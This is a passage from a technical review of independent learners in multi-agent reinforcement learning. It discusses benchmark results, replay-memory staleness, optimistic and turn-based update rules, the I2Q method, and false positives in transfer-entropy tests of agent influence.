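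In Space War, two ships fight with missiles that bounce off walls. DQN won 70% of its matches, close behind the recurrent version of MAPPO at 76% and MADDPG at 72%. As in the Pong tournament, a draw counted as a win for both sides, and about a third of the matches must have been draws for the percentages to add up.

The two remaining games combine teamwork with opposition. In Simple Tag, three slow predators chase one fast prey. Predators trained with DQN scored 3.2 each, while those trained with MAPPO scored 13.4 each. Lee and colleagues conclude that the independent predators never learned to trap the prey together. The agents in these two games had separate networks, unlike in Space Invaders, and Lee and colleagues attribute the lack of teamwork to this. They did not test predators that shared a network. MAPPO's predators also had separate policies, so cooperation does not require sharing.

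The scores are also hard to compare because each method's predators faced prey trained with the same method. DQN's prey had the best score, −4.9 against −20.8 for MAPPO's, but that could mean either weak predators or skilled prey. The same problem arises in the other game, Simple Adversary, where two agents must reach a target while misleading an adversary about where it is. Independent PPO had the best cooperating pair by far (34.2, against 9.1 for MAPPO), but it also had the worst adversary. Matches between one method's predators and another's prey would have shown which side was responsible.

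### Poker and hidden cards

A training score depends on the opponents or partners the agent trained with. In poker, researchers can instead measure exploitability, at least in versions small enough for a computer to work out the best response.

Poker, like matching pennies, is hard for greedy learners because equilibrium play can require randomizing between actions, which agents that always play their highest-valued action cannot do. Suppose there are 2 chips in the pot, and a player who is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand may bet 2 more. The opponent then folds or calls. If the player always bluffs with a losing hand, the opponent should always call. The player should then never bluff, so the opponent should always fold, which makes bluffing profitable again. At equilibrium, the player bluffs with half of its losing hands and the opponent calls half of the bets.

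Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, tested deep learners in Leduc poker, a tiny poker game with a six-card deck. Common reinforcement learning methods diverged, while Heinrich and Silver's method, neural fictitious self-play, approached a Nash equilibrium.

In neural fictitious self-play, each agent trains two networks. One is a DQN that learns a best response to the other agents' play. The other imitates the agent's past best responses and so represents its average policy. Each agent still learns only from its own experience, so the method is arguably a form of independent learning, but the agent mostly plays its average policy instead of its greedy one. In matching pennies, the average of past behaviour can approach equilibrium while the greedy actions keep switching.

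The method also scales beyond toy games to limit Texas hold'em, where Heinrich and Silver's agents approached the performance of superhuman programs that relied on a great deal of expert knowledge about poker.

### Unfamiliar partners

Cooperative games have no direct counterpart to exploitability, but a similar question is whether an agent can play well with partners it didn't train with. In the A/B game, one pair of learners may settle on A and another pair on B. Both training runs look successful, but an agent from the first pair and an agent from the second earn nothing together.

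The experiments in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measured this effect by training independent agents several times and then pairing agents from different runs. On one small laser-tag map, the mixed pairs earned 34.2% less reward than the original pairs. A method that trains each agent against a mixture of policies reduced the loss to 5.5%. In two other games, about gathering and finding paths, swapping partners caused no such loss.

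This result is evidence about independent training as a procedure, not a measurement of deep Q-networks in particular. Its main lesson is that the loss does not appear in the training scores and can be found only with at least two runs.

Tessera and colleagues designed a game to show how such private arrangements come about. In each round, each of four agents chooses an action and tries to predict what the other three will choose, and the team's reward depends on how accurate the predictions are. Each agent sees only what its two neighbours did in the previous round. The agents learned independently, with separate networks, but used PPO rather than Q-learning.

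The teams reached nearly the best possible score, 9.97 for agents with memory and 9.59 for agents without. But blind agents, which received no observations, also scored about 9. In Tessera and colleagues' measurements, the agents' actions depended very little on what they saw or remembered. The agents had become easy to predict, so they did not need to watch each other.

Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules. The scores fell by about half, to 4.80 with memory and 4.04 without. Some of that drop may be unavoidable, because the team's reward also counts the replacements' predictions, which might be poor. A second experiment gives more convincing evidence. Agents trained from scratch with two partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point, so no arrangement made in advance could work. Agents with memory learned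 to recognise the cycle, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed, so the same type of network that had ignored its observations did use them when the task required it.

Two agents that learn together can remove much of the non-stationarity by settling into habits that make them predictable to each other. Their training scores then rise smoothly, but the difficulty returns when an unfamiliar partner joins the team.

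Tessera and colleagues found signs of the same problem in common benchmarks. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand but their own, agents without memory did as well as agents with it. In a set of tasks where several agents control the limbs of one robot, agents without memory did better, and even blind agents made some progress.

### Features that go with success and failure

The number of agents is a poor guide to whether independent learners will succeed. In one of Matignon and colleagues' tests, 270 small actuators, each with its own Q-table, had to push an object across a surface to a goal. They did bring it there, but their policies were not stable. After 300 trials they needed about 20 steps, where the best policy takes about three, and the object still touched the penalized edges about four times per trial. At most 16 actuators touch or border on the object at any moment,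 so most of them cannot interfere with one another. Four agents failed nearly every time in a penalty game with random payoffs, where every agent's action affects the result in every round.

Some kinds of hidden information hurt independent Q-learners more than others. Foragers on the 10 × 10 grid scored 0.86 when they saw only two squares in each direction, compared with 0.93 when they saw everything. An item out of sight stays where it is, so an agent can search for it. The learners struggled when a partner held the missing information and they could get it only by learning a common code. In poker, the opponent has an incentive to hide its cards, and an agent cannot discover them by remembering more.

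A shared reward removes conflicts of interest but doesn't show which agent earned it. This ambiguity did little harm with two players in Space Invaders. In StarCraft, where teams had up to 27 units, replacing the agents' separate learning targets with a joint one greatly improved results on most maps that any method could win. Rare rewards were as much a problem for QMIX as for independent Q-learners.

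The games compared here differ in several ways at once. The 15 × 15 foraging task has more agents than the 8 × 8 one, a larger map and rarer rewards, so we cannot tell from the scores alone which of these made it hard.

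## Experiments that change one part of the learning process

Changing one part of the learning process while keeping the game fixed can separate causes that benchmark scores mix together. If the other agents' learning causes the problems, results should improve when researchers freeze those agents, correct for outdated experience or change the order in which the agents learn. However, most such changes also alter something else. For example, removing the replay memory eliminates outdated transitions but also the varied training batches that even a single DQN needs.

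### Outdated transitions in the replay memory

Old transitions in an independent learner's memory reflect policies that the other agents no longer follow. In the A/B game, each agent gets 10 for A/A and 5 for B/B. When the partner's probability of playing A falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the value of A falls from 8 to 3, but an estimate based on the old rounds is still 8.

The simplest remedy is to keep few or no old transitions. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), agents with separate DQNs play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Each agent discards its transitions after every update, so it trains only on its neighbours' recent behaviour. It does keep a target network, which it refreshes every 16 rounds. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design in Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends a small memory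 for the same reason, and adds that stored rewards are misleading even if the other agents have learned nothing since, because some followed exploratory moves.

The grid-world agents in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) share one network and one large replay memory of 100,000 transitions. Each transition is labelled with the number of the agent that produced it, so the network receives the agent's identity but not the age of the experience.

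Shrinking the replay memory is a weak test of whether the other agents cause poor performance. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad, 2019) cites work showing that a large memory can also hurt a DQN training alone.

Foerster and colleagues kept the replay memory and tried to correct for the age of the experiences in it. They trained teams of three and five marines in StarCraft against equal numbers of marines controlled by the game's built-in AI, which always attacks. Each agent controlled one marine and saw only the part of the map around it. The team earned a reward for damaging the enemy and for the health it had left at the end of the battle. Training lasted 2,500 battles, and the exploration rate ε fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500.

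Their first correction uses importance weights. Along with each transition, the agent stores the probability that the other agents' policies gave to the actions they took. When the agent trains on the transition, it multiplies the squared error by a weight:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{B} w_k\,\bigl(y_k-Q(s_k,a_k;\theta)\bigr)^2,\qquad w_k=\frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i,k}\mid s_k)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i,k}\mid s_k)}$$

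Here $y_k$ is the usual DQN target and $a_{-i,k}$ are the other agents' actions. In the A/B game, old rounds in which the partner played A get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and those in which it played B get 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted average payoff of A over the old rounds is then 0.8 × 0.375 × 10 = 3, which is A's current value.

The formula is exact only if every agent sees the full state. It also needs the other agents' action probabilities, which a strictly independent learner does not have.

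The second correction, the fingerprint, needs much less information. If an agent's Q-function took the other agents' policies as an extra input, the problem would become stationary, but the weights of several neural networks are far too large an input. Foerster and colleagues observed that the agent only has to distinguish the policies that occur in its own memory, which lie along a single path through training. They therefore added two numbers to each observation, the training iteration and the current ε. In the A/B game, a network with this input could learn that A was worth 8 early in training and 3 later, and then act on the later value.

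They compared these methods with ordinary replay and with no replay, using both recurrent networks and feed-forward ones, which see only the current observation.

Without replay, the agents did poorly in every setting. Once ε was small, they saw little except the results of their own greedy play, and their estimates for other situations became outdated or distorted. Ordinary replay did better in every case, although Foerster and colleagues had written that tracking the other agents' policies "seems hopeless" with a memory full of obsolete experience. In these battles, varied data helped more than outdated data hurt.

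The fingerprint greatly improved the feed-forward networks. The only difference from ordinary replay was the added information about the stage of training, so the improvement is good evidence that outdated data had been limiting their performance. When Foerster and colleagues gave a trained network the same opening observation with different values of ε, it predicted higher rewards for the low values that occur late in training, as it should.

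Importance weights helped the feed-forward networks only slightly, and adding them to the fingerprint brought no further gain. The weights work badly when policies are nearly deterministic. At ε = 0.02, a partner with ten actions plays its greedy action with probability 0.982 and each of the others with probability 0.002. If its greedy action has changed since the transitions were stored, most of them get a weight of 0.002/0.982, or about 0.002, while the rare ones in which it explored its current greedy action get about 491. A few transitions then dominate training. Foerster and colleagues limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2, which reduces the variance but makes the correction inexact.

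The corrections helped less with recurrent networks. Neither helped in three-against-three battles, although the fingerprint still helped in five-against-five ones. A recurrent network can detect when its allies are moving almost at random, a sign that the battle comes from early in training. Foerster and colleagues confirmed this by fitting a linear model that predicted ε fairly well from the network's internal memory, even when the network had no fingerprint.

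The balance between varied and outdated replay data may differ in other tasks. In *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents*, Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues (2022) trained DQNs in routers to choose where to forward data packets. Without replay, the plotted router's rewards swung widely from one training episode to the next. With replay, they swung less but did not rise as training went on.

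### One learner or two

Changing the number of agents that learn is a more direct test. Tayeen and colleagues simulated a network of 11 routers that carried data from one producer to one consumer at a constant rate. A learning router chose between two neighbouring routers, and its reward fell as the packets' round-trip time and the number of packets it had to resend increased.

In one experiment, only router N3 learned, and all the other routers forwarded packets along the best path. In the other, router N9, one of the two neighbours N3 could send packets to, learned at the same time. N3's rewards were lower and fluctuated more when both routers learned. Tayeen and colleagues attribute this to non-stationarity, because each router kept adjusting to the other's changes.

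However, N9 was fixed and optimal in the first experiment, while in the second it was changing and, at least at the start, inexperienced. A router that sends packets to a bad partner earns less even if that partner never changes, so the larger fluctuations are better evidence of non-stationarity than the lower rewards. A third run with N9 frozen at a mediocre policy would separate the effect of a poor partner from that of a changing one.

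A simple rule that always uses the path with the shortest delay, unless that path fails, delivered between 10% and 36% more data than four routers learning together. Some of this gap probably has causes other than the routers learning at the same time. Tayeen and colleagues note that rewards arrive late because packets take time to return, that routers near the producer see few packets to learn from, and that no router can tell whether its two paths overlap further on.

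Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, changed the environment and let all the agents keep learning. Their simulation had 16 traffic signals, each a tabular independent Q-learner, on a 4 × 4 grid of streets. Each signal's reward was the reduction in cars' waiting time at its intersection. Every 20,000 steps, the traffic switched between an even pattern and one with three times as many cars on each west–east route as on each north–south route.

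Before the first switch, the learners had cut the total waiting time to about 500 seconds, compared with about 2,200 under a fixed timetable. Waiting times rose sharply after the switch. Signals that observed both the queues and the density of approaching cars soon recovered, and later switches did not disturb them. Signals that observed only the queues did worse when the uneven pattern returned at step 60,000, because they had overwritten what they had learned about it. Coarser queue measurements made the problem worse, with waiting times up to three times as long after a switch.

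Alegre and colleagues remark that the other signals' learning "seemed to be a minor obstacle", but they did not isolate its effect. All 16 signals learned in every run that involved learning, so no run had a single learner for comparison. The researchers expect the effect to be clearer in more complex networks, where a signal that clears its own queue sends more cars to its neighbours. The study is stronger evidence that Q-learners can follow a large change in their environment if their observations reveal it.

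### Optimistic update rules

A third group of experiments changes how an agent reacts to lower-than-expected rewards. Let $\delta$ be the target minus the current estimate. Ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate by $\alpha\delta$ whether $\delta$ is positive or negative, while optimistic rules give negative values less weight. Matignon and colleagues' tabular experiments included two of these rules, distributed and hysteretic Q-learning.

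In distributed Q-learning, the update is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Bigl(Q(s,a),\; r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Bigr)$$

Hysteretic Q-learning has a second, smaller learning rate $\beta < \alpha$:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases}Q(s,a)+\alpha\delta & \text{if }\delta>0\\ Q(s,a)+\beta\delta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Lenient Q-learning ignores a negative gap with probability

$$\ell(s,a)=1-e^{-K\,\mathcal{T}(s,a)}$$

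and otherwise learns from it at the full rate $\alpha$. The temperature $\mathcal{T}(s,a)$ falls each time the agent tries that action in that state, and $K$ is a constant. At $K = 1$, the agent ignores 63% of negative gaps when the temperature is 1 and about 10% when it is 0.1. It starts out forgiving and ends up as an ordinary Q-learner.

Optimism is vulnerable to random payoffs, as Matignon and colleagues' tests showed. The climbing game shows how narrow the margin can be when the payoff of 7 for middle and centre is replaced by 14 or 0 with equal probability. The best joint action is still top and left, with a payoff of 11. The table gives the values at which the row agent's estimates settle under hysteretic updates, for small learning rates and a partner that plays at random.

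| β/α | Top | Middle | Bottom | Row agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Q-learning) | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | Bottom |
| 0.5 | −1.6 | −0.8 | 2.5 | Bottom |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 4.2 | Top |
| 0.01 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 4.9 | Middle |
| 0 (no negative updates) | 11 | 14 | 5 | Middle |

Too little optimism makes top look bad because of the −30 penalties, while too much makes middle look best because of the lucky payoff of 14. Both agents prefer their part of the best joint action only if β/α lies between about 0.07 and 0.14, and an independent learner cannot know this range in advance.

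In *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019) tested these rules with deep networks in a grid world that reproduces the climbing game. Two firemen each pick up one piece of equipment and then put out a fire together. If both bring an explosive device, they earn 0.8. Two extinguishers earn 0.6 and two fire blankets 0.4, while an explosive device with an extinguisher earns −1. Each agent had its own network and its own memory of 250,000 transitions. Palmer and colleagues ran each method 30 times in each setting.

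With fixed rewards, hysteretic agents with β = 0.5α mostly learned to bring two devices, as did lenient agents. At β = 0.9α, which is close to ordinary Q-learning, the hysteretic agents drifted towards the safe blankets. Palmer and colleagues then made the reward for two extinguishers random, setting it to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 otherwise, which kept its average at 0.6. With this random reward, the hysteretic agents with β = 0.5α chose extinguishers more often.

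Lenient agents coped better, but the lucky rewards misled them if they stayed lenient. If they stopped too early, a period of poor coordination could push them back to the safe choice. They also needed twice as many training episodes.

A less predictable environment could bring back the moving-target problem. When Palmer and colleagues added ten civilians who wandered about and blocked the way, the agents' Q-values fluctuated so much that the extinguisher's value often rose above the device's, and long periods of miscoordination followed.

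Whether the agents could see each other's choices also affected the results. In one layout, the firemen picked up their equipment in view of each other, and in the other they chose alone. Agents with β = 0.7α or 0.9α learned to bring two devices in many runs of the first layout but in only two runs of the second. An agent that can see its partner's choice can respond to it instead of guessing what the partner usually does. There were exceptions, including lenient agents, which succeeded more often in the second layout in two of the three reward settings.

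In Palmer and colleagues' own method, the agent keeps a range of total rewards that it attributes to good coordination, with a separate range for each type of equipment. It discards whole episodes whose total reward falls well below the range. This worked in nearly all settings. But the method needs a rule for identifying which kind of plan the agent followed in each episode, and it assumes that the penalty for miscoordination is lower than the worst reward for a coordinated plan.

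Optimistic rules have a mixed record outside such games. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Alternate Q-Learning*, cite studies in which hysteretic and lenient Q-learning did worse than ordinary independent Q-learning.

### Learning in turns

Su and colleagues changed only the order in which agents learn. In ordinary independent Q-learning, all the agents play for a while and then all update. In MA2QL, the method Su and colleagues propose, all the agents still play, but only one updates at a time while the others keep their policies fixed. In Arslan and Yüksel's fixed-policy phases, by contrast, all the agents learn at once.

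Su and colleagues prove that learning in turns converges in cooperative games where every agent observes the full state and stores its Q-values in a table. The other agents' policies stay fixed during an agent's turn, so the agent faces a single MDP and its estimates approach that MDP's true Q-values. Since all the agents share the same reward, a policy change that improves one agent's return improves everyone's. The joint policy therefore improves turn by turn until no agent can improve it alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

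The theorem requires each agent's estimates to come within a small distance $\xi$ of the true values in every turn. If an agent knows the rules of its MDP and updates its whole table at once, a sufficient number of updates is

$$t\;\ge\;\frac{\log\bigl((1-\gamma)\,\xi\bigr)-\log\bigl(2R+2\xi\bigr)}{\log\gamma},\qquad R=\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma$ = 0.9 with rewards of up to 1, 73 updates per turn bring the error below 0.1. The theorem also assumes that each agent has a single best action in every state, so that small errors cannot change which action looks best. Su and colleagues suggest adding a tiny random reward to break ties. The agents may not reach the best equilibrium, so two agents can still get stuck on B in the A/B game.

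The guarantee no longer holds with deep networks, because the replay memory still contains transitions from earlier turns. Su and colleagues kept these transitions to avoid wasting data.

Su and colleagues' experiments are a cleaner test of simultaneous learning than the router study. They gave ordinary independent Q-learning and MA2QL the same number of environment steps, the same number of updates per agent and replay memories of the same size, and the agents never shared parameters. They tuned the settings for independent Q-learning and reused them for MA2QL.

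The first test was a random cooperative game with 30 states and three agents with five actions each. Ordinary independent learners took about 2,000 training steps to settle. Agents that took turns needed fewer than 100 and ended with a higher, near-optimal return. They also did better across different amounts of randomness in the game and different exploration schedules.

MA2QL came out ahead even under the schedule that held ε at 1. If all the agents explored at that rate, they played at random regardless of what they had learned, so each faced the same fixed environment whether the agents learned in turns or all at once. The advantage in that case must have come from something other than a more stable environment, perhaps from the larger number of updates that an agent makes in a row during its turn.

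In three tasks where five or seven agents had to form patterns, agents that took turns learning (MA2QL) ended up with better joint policies than ordinary learners. The ordinary learners were faster at first in two of the tasks, but their rewards sometimes fell late in training. MA2QL, using a variant of Q-learning for continuous actions, also did better on three simulated robots in which different agents controlled different joints. In StarCraft, both methods won every battle on an easy map, and MA2QL did better on two harder ones.

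Why should turns help when the memory still holds old data? Su and colleagues bound the error that outdated data cause in the target:

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;r_{\max}\,D$$

$D$ measures how far the other agents' current joint policy is from their average policy over the memory. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that these two policies assign to any set of joint actions. At $\gamma$ = 0.99, a $D$ of 0.01 allows an error slightly larger than the maximum reward for one step. Su and colleagues argue that $D$ is smaller when only one agent changes at a time. Their argument is most convincing when the memory covers less than one turn. Every agent changes over a full cycle of turns, so a long memory may contain nearly as wide a range of old policies as it would with simultaneous learning.

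The length of the turns also matters. In a simulated hopping robot with three agents, short turns of 4,000 updates beat ordinary learning but still produced a mediocre joint policy. Beyond a certain length, longer turns changed the speed of learning but not the final result. Taking turns requires the agents to agree on a schedule, which is a small departure from full independence.

### Assuming that partners respond perfectly

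*I2Q* (Jiang and Lu, 2022) removes the moving target by having each agent learn the value of an action assuming that its partners respond to it as well as possible, rather than as they currently do. The next state then follows the "ideal transition probabilities".

$$P_i^{\text{ideal}}(s'\mid s,a_i)=P\bigl(s'\mid s,a_i,a^*_{-i}\bigr),\qquad a^*_{-i}=\arg\max_{a_{-i}}Q^*(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

where $Q^*$ is the value of the joint action under the best joint policy. These probabilities depend only on the game, so they stay the same while the partners learn. Q-learning on them gives each action the value $\max_{a_{-i}}Q^*(s,a_i,a_{-i})$. In the A/B game, A is always worth 10 and B always 5, and both agents choose A.

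An independent learner does not see its partners' actions, so it has to find the ideal transitions indirectly. Each agent learns a value for every pair of a state and a next state:

$$Q^{ss}(s,s')=r+\gamma\max_{s''}Q^{ss}(s',s'')$$

This equation contains no actions, and Jiang and Lu assume that the reward depends only on $s$ and $s'$. In a deterministic game, an old transition from $s$ to $s'$ therefore remains a correct example whatever the partners' policies were at the time. The agent then assumes that each of its own actions will lead to the most valuable next state it can reach with that action. In the deep version, a neural network predicts this state.

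The proof needs two main assumptions. The first is that only one joint policy is optimal. If both A/A and B/B paid 10, each agent would value its two actions equally, and one might pick A while the other picked B. Jiang and Lu suggest adding a small, fixed random reward to every transition to break such ties. (This works only if all the agents add the same one.)

The second assumption is that the game is deterministic. In a random game, the agent mistakes a lucky next state for one that its partners could bring about. If the predicted next state has probability $p$ and rewards vary by at most $\Delta r$, the error in the agent's Q-values is at most

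$$\frac{\Delta r}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-\gamma p}$$

At $\gamma$ = 0.9 and $\Delta r$ = 1, this is 0.9 for $p$ = 0.99 and 5.3 for $p$ = 0.9. The values range over at most 10.

Jiang and Lu first compared their method, I2Q, with ordinary independent Q-learning on 100 random cooperative games with two agents, storing the Q-values in tables. Only I2Q reached the best joint policy. Raising the exploration rate ε from 0.1 to 0.7 made I2Q learn faster but made the ordinary learners worse, because they learned to respond to partners that acted mostly at random.

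They then placed between two and five agents on a line, with a narrow region of high reward at the centre, an area without reward around it and a wide region of low reward further out. Ordinary and hysteretic independent learners always settled for the low reward, while I2Q reached the centre. I2Q still succeeded with random disturbances of up to 30% of an agent's largest step, but sometimes failed at 40% and 50%.

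I2Q adds several components to independent Q-learning, so its lead alone is not enough to identify which one was responsible. In a further experiment, Jiang and Lu kept the network that predicts the next state but removed its preference for valuable states, so that it just learned from the memory. The agents got stuck at the low reward again. The improvement therefore came from the assumption that partners respond well, not from predicting the next state.

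I2Q also outperformed ordinary independent learners on simulated robots and on StarCraft maps, where agents see only part of the state and the theorem does not apply. Jiang and Lu acknowledge that fully decentralised methods may do worse than methods with centralised training, such as QMIX, on hard StarCraft maps.

### Testing whether learners influence each other

Non-stationarity can also mislead researchers who analyse training data. To test whether two agents have begun to react to each other, researchers can compute transfer entropy, which measures how much one agent's current action helps predict the other's next action beyond what the other's own current action reveals. They usually recompute it many times with the first agent's actions shuffled, and infer an influence if the real value is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

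Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied this test to pairs of agents from separate training runs. These agents had never interacted, so every positive result was false. A sound test at the 5% level should flag about 5% of such pairs. The test flagged all 2,000 pairs in a public goods game and 99.95% in a coordination game.

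This happens because both agents change during training. Suppose two unconnected agents each cooperate half the time in the first half of training and 1% of the time in the second. A round in which the first agent cooperates is almost certainly from the first half, so the second agent cooperates in that round with probability 49%. If the first agent defects, the probability is 17%. Shuffling removes this correlation, so the original data, compared with the shuffled data, looks like evidence that the agents influence each other.

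Papadopoulos and Psannis then changed the exploration schedule and the type of learner. In this experiment, each learner played the public-goods game against an opponent that always defected, so no other agent was learning. The tabular figures come from 400 pairs per row and the DQN figures from 200.

| Learner and exploration | Pairs flagged, whole run | Pairs flagged, last third only |
|---|---|---|
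| Tabular, ε falls at the same rate for all agents | 100% | 2.2% |
| Tabular, ε falls at a different rate for each agent | 100% | 2.8% |
| Tabular, constant ε | 23.5% | 3.3% |
| DQN, ε falls at the same rate for all agents | 100% | 1.5% |
| DQN, constant ε | 44.0% | not run |

Falling exploration explains most, but not all, of the false results. With constant ε, the agents' own learning still changed their behaviour enough to cause false results, and the effect was larger for DQNs than for tabular agents. The effect also varied a lot, and one of the ten DQN seeds gave 100%. Papadopoulos and Psannis suggest that the replay memory and the target network also contribute to the change.

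Ignoring the first 8,000 of the 12,000 rounds, before ε became constant, cut the rate to 3.05% in the main public-goods experiment but only to 11.8% in the coordination game. Shuffling actions only within short blocks of training time worked better overall, giving rates of 5.25% and 5.50% respectively. The shuffled copies then keep the slow changes, so those changes no longer count as evidence. But with four learners in the public-goods game, the rate was still 8.2% after ignoring the early rounds and 9.8% with the block method. Researchers can avoid the problem by freezing the trained policies and recording new games, because the agents' behaviour then no longer drifts with training time.
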